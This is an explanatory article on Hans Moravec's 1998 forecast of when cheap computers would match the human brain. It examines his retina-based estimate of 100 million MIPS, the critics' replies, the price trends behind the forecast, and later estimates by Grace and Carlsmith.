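# Moravec's 1998 forecast of when computer hardware would match the human brain

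## How Moravec measured the brain, 1976 to 1998

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent his early career developing vehicles that navigated by camera, first at Stanford University and then at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1998 he published *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He estimated that a computer would need to run about 100 trillion instructions a second to do the work of a human brain, and predicted that cheap machines of that speed would arrive in the 2020s. The predicted date depends on his estimate of the speed required, which he had been revising since 1976.

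Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A hundred trillion instructions a second (10^14) is 100 million MIPS. Later writers mostly use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part. The units differ because many instructions do no arithmetic and one instruction on a modern chip can perform many operations. People usually ignore the difference for estimates that could be off by a factor of ten or more. Human-equivalent hardware means a computer whose speed and memory equal an estimate of the brain's, whether or not anyone has the software to use them.

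### Why the machines looked too slow

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle through cluttered terrain using a television camera. The program tracked objects from one picture to the next and estimated their distance from how far they appeared to move. He ran it on a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, which ran at a little under 1 MIPS. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1976 essay that he revised in 1978, he complained that each picture took several minutes to process. He needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change to the program had helped, so every experiment took hours. Many of the improvements he wanted to try would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

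Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were good enough and the field lacked theory. McCarthy jokingly put the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier, the age of the PDP-10, had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

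McCarthy was thinking of the best program anyone might ever write, while Moravec was estimating the computing power needed by programs that people already knew how to write. No estimate of Moravec's kind can refute McCarthy, because somebody may always find a method that needs less of it. Moravec replied that people find such methods by using fast machines. He pointed out that aeroplane builders refined their aerodynamics after they had engines strong enough to get a clumsy machine off the ground.

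In the 1976 essay, Moravec estimated the size of the gap in two ways. One was based on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as edge detection, to the whole image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations per second, each on a million-pixel image. A PDP-10 running tightly hand-written code needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching the visual cortex would take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. He then reduced this by roughly a factor of ten, because a program can skip operations that a given part of the image does not need, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s for human vision.

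The other route ignored what the brain does and counted how fast its state can change. Moravec defined the compute power of any system as

CP = log2(N) / t

where N is the number of states the system could move to next and t is the time a move takes. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and each free to switch every millisecond. N is then 2 to the power of 40 billion, and the compute power is 40 × 10^9 bits in a thousandth of a second, or 40 × 10^12 bits per second. For the PDP-10 he got about 8.5 million bits per second, from the choice of instruction, register and memory location that it makes each microsecond. He called the gap about a million. The division actually gives 4.7 million.

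That calculation is much the weaker of the two, because Moravec counted every switch in the brain but only instructions in the computer. He noted in the essay that a processor with 100,000 components, each able to switch in 100 nanoseconds, has a compute power of 10^12 bits per second if someone can rewire it freely for each task. By that measure, the brain leads by a factor of 40. Nobody could have used a PDP-10 that way, but a method that gives a ratio of 40 or 4.7 million, depending on what one counts, is not very informative. By the 1980s he had dropped it and gone back to estimating from vision.

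### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice of vision as the yardstick. In the caption to *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, a chart from his 1998 book, he put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction a second. Measuring the brain by arithmetic would therefore make it look extremely weak. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec attributed this weakness to evolution, since our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, and perhaps a hundred thousand to practise abstract reasoning. The programs of the early 1970s supported his view. Those that reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while those that controlled robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec chose vision because he wanted to measure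 neural tissue on a job that it does efficiently.

He also needed a piece of the brain whose job programmers had already reproduced, and that pointed to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec described it in the book chapter *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), about 100 million neurons there turn light into signals on the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, and what it reports is a difference in brightness, either across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). The retina seems to get through about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to make one detection of the same sort. So:

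- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of brain volume to retina volume = 100 million MIPS for the brain

Moravec had long used the figure of 100 instructions. A PDP-10 that runs about one instruction per microsecond and takes 160 seconds to process a million pixels uses about 160 instructions per pixel.

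Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* already used the figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina, but it used a different multiplier to scale up to the whole brain. In his 2004 retrospective, Moravec recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons in the book and got 10 trillion operations a second (10^13). That estimate requires a multiplier of 10,000, but the neuron counts, 100 billion in the brain and 100 million in the retina, give only 1,000. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the method in a 2020 report on brain computation for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, quotes a remark from the 1988 book that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average. Moravec was therefore probably already using a compromise between neuron count and volume. By 1998 he was scaling by volume alone, and the estimate rose tenfold.

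Moravec defended the change in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with readers that the journal published beside the article. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, because both options require the same materials and energy. Natural selection should therefore favor the most computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) might do as much computation as fifty small ones.

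The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. Moravec gave the brain 1,500 cubic centimetres and described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina would have to occupy 0.015 cubic centimetres, which at that thickness is a patch about five and a half millimetres on a side.

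Real retinas are much bigger. Carlsmith's report cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's dimensions of 2,500 square millimetres by 0.16 millimetres, which give a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. That area must be too large, since the surface of an eyeball 24 millimetres across is only about 1,800 square millimetres and the retina lines just part of it. A more usual figure is about 1,100, which is still eleven times Moravec's square centimetre. The clinical study *Macular retinal and choroidal thickness in unilateral relentless placoid chorioretinitis* gives an average thickness of 0.30 millimetres for healthy eyes, but only from a handful of patients and only for the macula, the central region. If the retina has an area of 1,100 square millimetres and is between 0.16 and 0.30 millimetres thick, the brain has between 4,500 and 8,500 times its volume.

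The table multiplies the same 1,000 MIPS by each of the ratios on offer. The rows for neurons, energy and synapses use Carlsmith's ranges.

| Basis for scaling | Brain-to-retina ratio | Estimate for the brain, in MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 million |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 million |
| Volume, with a retina of realistic size | 4,500 to 8,500 | 4.5 to 8.5 million |
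| Volume, with the dimensions in the 1998 paper | at least 30,000 | at least 30 million |
| Volume ratio as Moravec stated it | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 100 million to 1 billion |

Moravec switched to volume because he thought neuron counts gave too low an answer. With a realistic retinal volume, however, his new method gives a slightly lower figure than the one he was replacing. If computers double in power every year, as he believed they were doing in the late 1990s, an error of this size shifts the forecast by only about four years. A defender of 100 million MIPS could still scale by synapse count, which is arguably more relevant than cell count or volume, though Carlsmith could not trace the source of the retinal synapse count behind that row.

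Moravec knew that this was the weak part of his estimate. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called it "a risky extrapolation" that would have to do until something better was available. In another, *Ripples and Puddles*, he stated the underlying assumption that, although most of the brain remains mysterious, all its neurons seem to do about as much work as those of the visual system.

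### The checks from chess and memory

Moravec had two further arguments that 100 million MIPS was about right. One was based on IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second using 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers use about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 trillion instructions a second (200 million × 16,000) to match that speed. That is about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he took the closeness of the chess match as support for the retina calculation.

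The Deep Blue match lends very little support to Moravec's estimate. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The figure of 1/30 comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate that the match is supposed to confirm. If Moravec had kept his 1988 estimate, Kasparov's efficiency would have had to be about 1/3, which sounds no less plausible for the best player in history. Nothing else determines the number either, since by Moravec's own reckoning people doing arithmetic get less than one part in 10^14 of their brains' power.

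The match could set at most a lower bound on the brain's computing power, because Kasparov cannot have used more than his whole brain. Even that bound holds only if searching through positions is an efficient way to play chess, and McCarthy thought it was very inefficient. He thought chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and that once researchers understood the mechanisms human players use, they could write programs that played at human strength with far less computation.

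The memory argument rests on better evidence because it does not use the retina. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Moravec supposed that each can hold about one byte, which makes 100 trillion bytes, or 100 million megabytes. He had also noticed that computers have tended throughout their history to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. The original Macintosh of 1984, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, could run only small programs. The last machine in that line had the same speed and four megabytes, and its users found it intolerably slow. The brain's estimated 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS fit the same ratio.

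The exactness is partly luck. One byte per synapse is a round guess, although Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who commented on the paper, thought that experience with neural models supported it. The constant ratio of speed to memory reflects what computer buyers want, and Moravec himself listed exceptions: audio processors and aircraft controllers have far more speed than memory, and flying insects probably do too. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that each synapse passes about a hundred signals a second and stores about a byte. He concluded that anyone simulating a brain neuron by neuron would run short of speed long before memory. The synapse count is therefore decent evidence of how much memory a brain-like machine needs, but almost no evidence of how fast it must be.

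### Sandberg, Hughes and the microtubules

Sandberg questioned the scaling. He wrote that the retina is highly optimised, rather uniform and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute considerably more. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would gladly use another structure if he had convincing computer equivalents for one. He thought his figure could be too high if evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue because vision matters so much to survival, or too low if the need to stay thin and transparent had limited the retina's computation.

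Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume and wanted to scale by neuron count instead. He took the brain to have 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that 100 million MIPS "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so by Sandberg's own method Moravec's figure was one or two orders of magnitude too large. Moravec's reply defended scaling by volume and did not mention the error.

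Sandberg's rival estimate did come out higher, at a hundred times Moravec's number. He took 30 billion cells in the cortex and grouped them into columns of about 100 cells, with each column representing a single state. That gives 3 × 10^8 columns, which he rounded to 10^8. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second per link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS. Without the rounding, the total would be nine times as high, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle also reached 10^16, using 10^15 synapses at ten impulses a second.

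Moravec rejected any calculation of this type. He replied that the relation between primitive switching and useful computation depends heavily on how a system is organized, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." He was in effect disowning his own 1976 calculation, and rightly, since the PDP-10 shows how much the amount of switching can differ from the amount of useful work. But he could not offer any direct measurement of the final computation outside the retina.

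Another reader, Paul Hughes, asked why Moravec treated neurons as simple on/off switches. Every neuron contains microtubules, protein filaments that form part of the cell's internal skeleton. Hughes argued that if these turn out to compute, the estimate would have to go up by at least a factor of 100. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, answered that all complex cells have microtubules, including paramecia, and that he saw no evidence that they played any part in the brain's computation.

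Moravec had another reply, which works even if Hughes is right about the biology. His comparison starts from the output of the whole retina, which a 1,000-MIPS computer can match, rather than from neurons. The estimate therefore already includes whatever microtubules contribute inside the retina. This reasoning requires that microtubules do no more elsewhere in the brain than they do in the eye, and that the list of the retina's outputs is complete. Moravec allowed for the chance that the list is incomplete and the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

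The retina does more than Moravec counted. Carlsmith lists several functions that neuroscientists have since catalogued: the retina anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to enormous changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. None of these is edge or motion detection in Moravec's sense, so 1,000 MIPS is too low an estimate for everything the retina does. How much too low is hard to say, but later attempts to model the retina's output in detail have produced far higher estimates.

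### What 100 million MIPS would run

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, rather than simulating each cell. Bostrom estimated that copying a brain cell by cell would take about 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure.

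Bostrom also pointed out that a programmer has to know what a thousand-neuron group does to write an efficient substitute for it. People knew this for the retina but not for most of the cortex. If the only way to find out were to build a whole working brain first, the efficient substitutes would come too late to help build one.

The figure is the speed needed to run a finished program, so it also leaves out the computation needed for learning. Moravec expected manufacturers to train the programs separately, on machines with perhaps 1,000 times the power that would fit inside a robot, and then copy the results into each robot they sold.

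## The 1998 forecast and its first critics

In 1998, nobody could buy the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated it would take to match the human brain. The largest experimental supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. To forecast a date, Moravec worked out how much computing power $1,000 bought, how fast that amount was growing, and when it would reach 100 million MIPS.

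### The price curve

Moravec plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators, by the MIPS that $1,000 would buy. In the caption *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), he credited students in a computer architecture class at New York University with gathering the figures for 1987 to 1994. The amount of computing that a fixed sum buys rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, which is 20 doublings, or one every two years. By his account, the doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to 12 months in the late 1990s.

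An adding machine executes no instructions, so he needed a common measure. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the formula from *Mind Children*:

computer power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time) / 8]

The numerator is the information in one operation, in bits, and the denominator is the average time an operation takes, with seven additions for every multiplication. Moravec had applied a formula based on the same idea to the brain in 1976, but it works better here because every machine on the graph does arithmetic. For recent computers he used standard benchmark programs, which he said usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size moves the forecast by one doubling time.

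Nordhaus compared 253 devices and confirmed the fast growth of the 1990s. He found that the cost of computing halved about every 11 months between the 1980s and the 1990s. Over the two decades before that, it halved only every 27 to 29 months, which was slower than in the 1960s, so growth slowed before it sped up. Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar dip, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), though they and Nordhaus relied on data from the same collector. Moravec thought his curve hinted at still shorter doubling times to come, but a growth rate that has both fallen and risen gives much less reason to expect them.

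The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Moravec put the computers available to individual robotics programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which had to grow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, to match the human brain. The 500 MIPS figure is generous for a $1,000 computer, since a year later he priced a laptop of just over 500 MIPS at $1,600. In a model he made for his critics, he started from 100 MIPS, which leaves 19.9 doublings.

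| Doubling time | Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998 | Starting from 100 MIPS in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.6 years, about 2016 | 19.9 years, about 2018 |
| 18 months | 26.4 years, about 2024 | 29.9 years, about 2028 |
| 24 months | 35.2 years, about 2033 | 39.9 years, about 2038 |

Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate", but with the 12-month doubling time he had just reported, they would appear before 2020. His date fits a doubling time of 18 months, the figure Bostrom also used that year. Moravec did not explain the difference, but it meant that growth could slow to its 1980s pace and still produce the hardware before 2030.

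### Why $1,000?

Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the human brain by about 2008, long before cheap machines were. He doubted that anyone would use a supercomputer to do what any person can do when scientists needed it for physical simulations. He thought a humanlike machine would be worth building only once it was cheaper than a person, which he took to mean a "brain" priced at about $1,000.

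Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, thought this threshold was far too low. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and people earn several hundred times that. She thought someone would build an AI by the time it cost $1 million, roughly the value of a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years. At 40 hours a week, that worker would cost about $310,000, so her figure requires the machine to work most of the night as well. Raising the threshold a thousandfold brings the date forward by ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years.

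Grace is right about wages, and the demand for simulations doesn't justify Moravec's figure, since a customer who wants both can buy two machines. A better argument for a low threshold is that AI laboratories had little money, and Moravec believed researchers would need their own human-equivalent machines to experiment on before they could write the programs.

### Warnings that chips would stop improving

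The forecast depended on growth continuing for up to three more decades. In 1996, magazines and newspapers carried warnings that progress in electronics might end in about a decade. Features on chips were approaching 0.1 micrometres, and transistors would soon be so small that electrons would tunnel out of them. A new factory cost nearly a billion dollars.

Moravec replied that engineers had made the same prediction in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips measured 3 micrometres. They had worried about heat, about radiation erasing memory cells, and about components with too few impurity atoms to behave alike. Manufacturers then adopted shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages, better insulators and other techniques that had been in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. On the cost of factories, he pointed out that cheaper ones could make the same chips in smaller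 quantities, at a higher price per chip.

One false alarm is weak evidence that the next will also be false. Moravec was confident that existing techniques would last another decade and yield chips of over 100,000 MIPS, about a thousandth of the 100 million MIPS he thought would match the brain. To close that gap, he looked to single-electron transistors and quantum dots, switches that exploit the wavelike behaviour of electrons and work better as they shrink. Laboratories had so far run them mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. He expected them to work at room temperature once they shrank to about 0.01 micrometres, and to gradually take over the chips, so that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS "before 2030". The last ten doublings in his forecast therefore depended on a technology that nobody had yet manufactured.

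### Hardware in the 2020s, human skills by mid-century

Moravec expected machines to match human abilities some twenty years after cheap hardware matched the human brain. He compared human abilities to a landscape and growing computer power to a flood. Around 1950 the water began to cover the lowlands, such as arithmetic and rote memorization. By 1998 it had reached the foothills of theorem proving and chess. The peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. If the water kept rising at the same rate, he expected it to cover them "within another half century", or by about 2048.

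Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article in *Scientific American*, also keeps the two apart. The headline says that by 2050 robots with 100-million-MIPS brains will start to rival human intelligence. Moravec went further in the text, predicting a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities by 2040 and robots that surpass people "well before 2050".

The article also moved the hardware date. Moravec wrote that a typical PC was a million times too weak and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". But a millionfold increase is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the yearly doubling he reported in the same paragraph. His estimate of 30 or 40 years implies a doubling every 18 to 24 months. It would make the hardware cheap between 2029 and 2039, just before he expected the robots to arrive.

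Moravec expected four generations of robots, with the brainpower of a lizard (5,000 MIPS), a mouse (100,000), a monkey (5 million) and a human (100 million). In the preface to his book *Robot*, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he gave each generation a decade and explained that he had matched the animals' brains to steadily rising computer power. Going from lizard to human in the 30 years after 2010 requires computer power to double only every 25 months. He therefore either assumed slower growth than his graph shows or allowed extra time for software, but he didn't say which.

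### One MIPS for thirty years

Many AI researchers found a few centuries more believable than a few decades, given how little the field had achieved in its first fifty years. Moravec answered that AI had stalled for thirty of those years because the computers it used had become no faster. Computer power overall grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, yet AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter summary from *Robot*, he blamed shrinking budgets. The money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

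By 1990 a $1,000 PC provided 1 MIPS. There was no need to buy anything cheaper, so power rose instead of prices falling, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars across the country. In 1996 the program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The same run at 1 MIPS would have taken almost five years. Moravec noted in the caption *The big freeze* (1998) that chess was the main exception to the earlier stall in computing power, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

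Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the fastest one that any researcher has, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had anything faster than 1 MIPS. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which linked thousands of small processors.

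On a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec had himself tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on 4,096 processors. Delays in passing data between them kept the speed to about 40 MIPS at most, compared with 20 for his desktop computer. As for firing people, he estimated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would gain about seven years, but that the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining site would still have ten times as much money, so by Moravec's logic the plan would still gain time.

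Moravec responded with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, that the computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, and that the price of computing halves every year. In the model, full AI arrives when each researcher's machine reaches 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers kept | Computing for each | Full AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 × | year 19 |
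| 125 | 8 × | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 × | year 14 |

Concentrating the computers saves so little time because a hundredfold increase in computing power is fewer than seven doublings. Moravec reassigned the fired researchers' computers but not their salaries, which would save at most another year. He did not believe the bottom row himself, since ten people could not get through the necessary trial and error in 14 years. Hanson replied that the model then needed a rule for how the rate of successful trials depends on both the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He noted that if adding workers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

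Hanson also noted that Moravec's examples were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which had all improved with faster machines. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power. They chose problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Moravec answered that intuition needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also help gather that knowledge faster. Moravec conceded that a sudden large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks, but thought that for now computing power was the limit. He hoped a commercial robot industry would gather the data.

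Moravec's own paper contains a better answer. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs for reading print used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best programs learned everything that way. If a program can learn what it needs to know, its lack of knowledge is partly due to a lack of computing power. But Moravec's examples all came from perception, so they left open whether programs could learn common sense the same way.

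Moravec's emphasis on speed surprised Duch. The "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and not much had come of it. Duch thought a machine also needs the right structure, which is relatively simple for chess, harder for Go and harder still for everyday thinking. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This shows that speed is necessary, as Duch had already agreed, but not how to get the right structure. Moravec relied on evolution for that, since it had built up brains in small steps, each useful in itself. He thought engineers could take the same steps and occasionally look to biology for answers.

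Other readers thought Moravec was too cautious. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could replace each of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors. For under $6,000 in parts, a desktop computer would then perform at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS on many kinds of problem. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed, although by Moravec's estimate this machine would still be 30 times too slow. Moravec replied that special hardware often loses its advantage quickly, and that Motorola was leaving the modem business because ordinary processors could now do the work.

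David Villa asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI. Villa argued that it might prove machine intelligence is possible, and that $30 or $40 million might buy a mind beyond the human level that could help build cheaper ones. Moravec thought the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed in the payoff. He said physics had also been poorly funded until the atomic bomb. He added that spending more increases computing power only in proportion to the money spent, while waiting multiplies the power that the same money can buy. He was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash project that might save a few years. The 2020 date is almost thirty years earlier than the one in the flood passage, and earlier than his date for cheap hardware.

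### How the dates moved

In the 1970s Moravec himself had wanted a crash project. He concluded in his 1976 essay that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years. He recalled in 2004 that he had imagined linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme that would cost a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he had given up on that plan and expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about twenty years.

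*Mind Children* (1988) gave two dates for computers to reach the necessary 10 trillion operations a second: before 2010 for a supercomputer costing $10 million, and by 2030 for a personal computer costing $1,000. It also predicted that robots half a century later would reason far better than people, and see and move about as well. McCarthy read the manuscript for the publisher. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", and asked Moravec to be franker about the wishful thinking elsewhere in the book. He accepted the projected growth in computer power but disagreed that AI had to wait for it.

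Moravec later misremembered the price in his 1988 forecast. Both the 1998 preface and the 2004 retrospective give it as $10,000, but one says the machine would take forty years and the other says it would arrive in "about 2020 or 2030". The book's two dates imply that the price would fall ten-thousandfold over twenty years, halving every 18 months. On that trend, a $10,000 machine would arrive in about 2025, so the remembered dates roughly fit the remembered price, but the book's forecast was more ambitious.

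In a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec predicted that personal computers would match human intelligence in less than fifty years. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he also predicted that year that by around 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots.

| Written | Hardware at a very high price | Cheap hardware | Machines that match people |
|---|---|---|---|
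| 1976 | within ten years | | perhaps by the next decade |
| Late 1970s | about 2000 | | |
| 1988 | before 2010 | by 2030 | about 2038 |
| 1995 | | before 2045 | about 2040 |
| 1998 | about 2008 | 2020s | 2038 (preface) to 2048 (flood) |
| 1999 | | 2029 to 2039 | 2040 |
| 2008 | | 2028 to 2038 | 2040 |

The date for expensive hardware to match the human brain slipped by more than twenty years, mainly because nobody paid for the hardware. Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold in 1998, but the date for cheap hardware moved much less because he had also found that computing power was growing faster.

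The final row comes from Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008, often cited as 2009), an updated version of the 1999 article. In it Moravec wrote that PCs were still 10,000 times too weak and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace took this as a longer forecast, which Moravec seemed to have made because cost reductions had "abated" since 1990. It is longer than the 1998 paper's forecast but gives almost the same dates as the 1999 article. That article also included the remark about cost, meaning that buyers had stopped choosing cheaper machines and were getting faster ones for the same money.

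Growth had nevertheless slowed, according to Moravec's own figures. In 1999 he cited a $1,600 laptop that ran at just over 500 MIPS, and in 2008 a $1,099 laptop that ran at about 10,000. Computing power per dollar had therefore grown 29-fold in nine years, doubling every 22 months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in about 2033.

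## From the retina estimate to biological anchors, 2005 to 2026

Later forecasters kept Moravec's method of estimating the brain's computing power and then using the falling price of computing to predict when hardware would match it, but their estimates of that power differed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put it at 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means simulating its parts closely enough that the whole behaves the same way. They got 10^18 FLOP/s for simulating neurons firing at one another, 10^22 for also simulating the electrical behaviour inside each cell, and 10^25 for including the cell's chemistry.

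The emulation figures don't contradict Moravec's, which was for an efficient substitute rather than a cell-by-cell copy.

### Three dollars an hour

In April 2015 Grace worked out what each of these brains would cost to run. She converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

where MFLOPS is millions of FLOP/s. That gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One FLOP/s cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour, so Moravec's brain came to about $3 an hour. She estimated that prices were falling tenfold every four years.

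| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The $3 figure is compatible with Moravec's date in the 2020s because his forecast was for a machine that cost $1,000 to buy, a threshold Grace thought far too low. At her price of $3 per billion FLOP/s, the machine would have cost $90,000 in 2015. If prices kept falling at the rate she estimated, it would cost $1,000 in about 2023.

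By Grace's estimate, a computer that matched Moravec's figure for the brain's speed had cost less than a $100-an-hour worker for six years, but robots had not replaced such workers. She concluded that if Moravec's number was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. She couldn't tell which assumption was wrong. She wrote that if people could be sure hardware had passed human equivalence uneventfully, they could at least rule out the idea that progress in AI depends almost entirely on hardware.

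### A second look at the retina

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wanted a better brain estimate for its AI forecasts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and redid Moravec's calculation among others, but relied more on counting synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 spike a second. At one FLOP per spike, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allowed up to a hundred times more for complications in how synapses work and learn, which raises the top of the range to 10^17. Moravec's 10^14 falls inside this range, but so would many other estimates.

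Carlsmith estimated the retina's computation from two newer neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Researchers had trained them to predict the firing of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. He estimated that a 2019 model by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, built from salamander data, needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and that a 2017 model by Batty and colleagues, built from primate data, needs about 10^8. Moravec had budgeted 1,000 operations a second per cell. At the newer rates, a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what Moravec gave the whole brain. Scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, whereas the same scaling factors applied to Moravec's retina estimate give 10^12 to 10^15.

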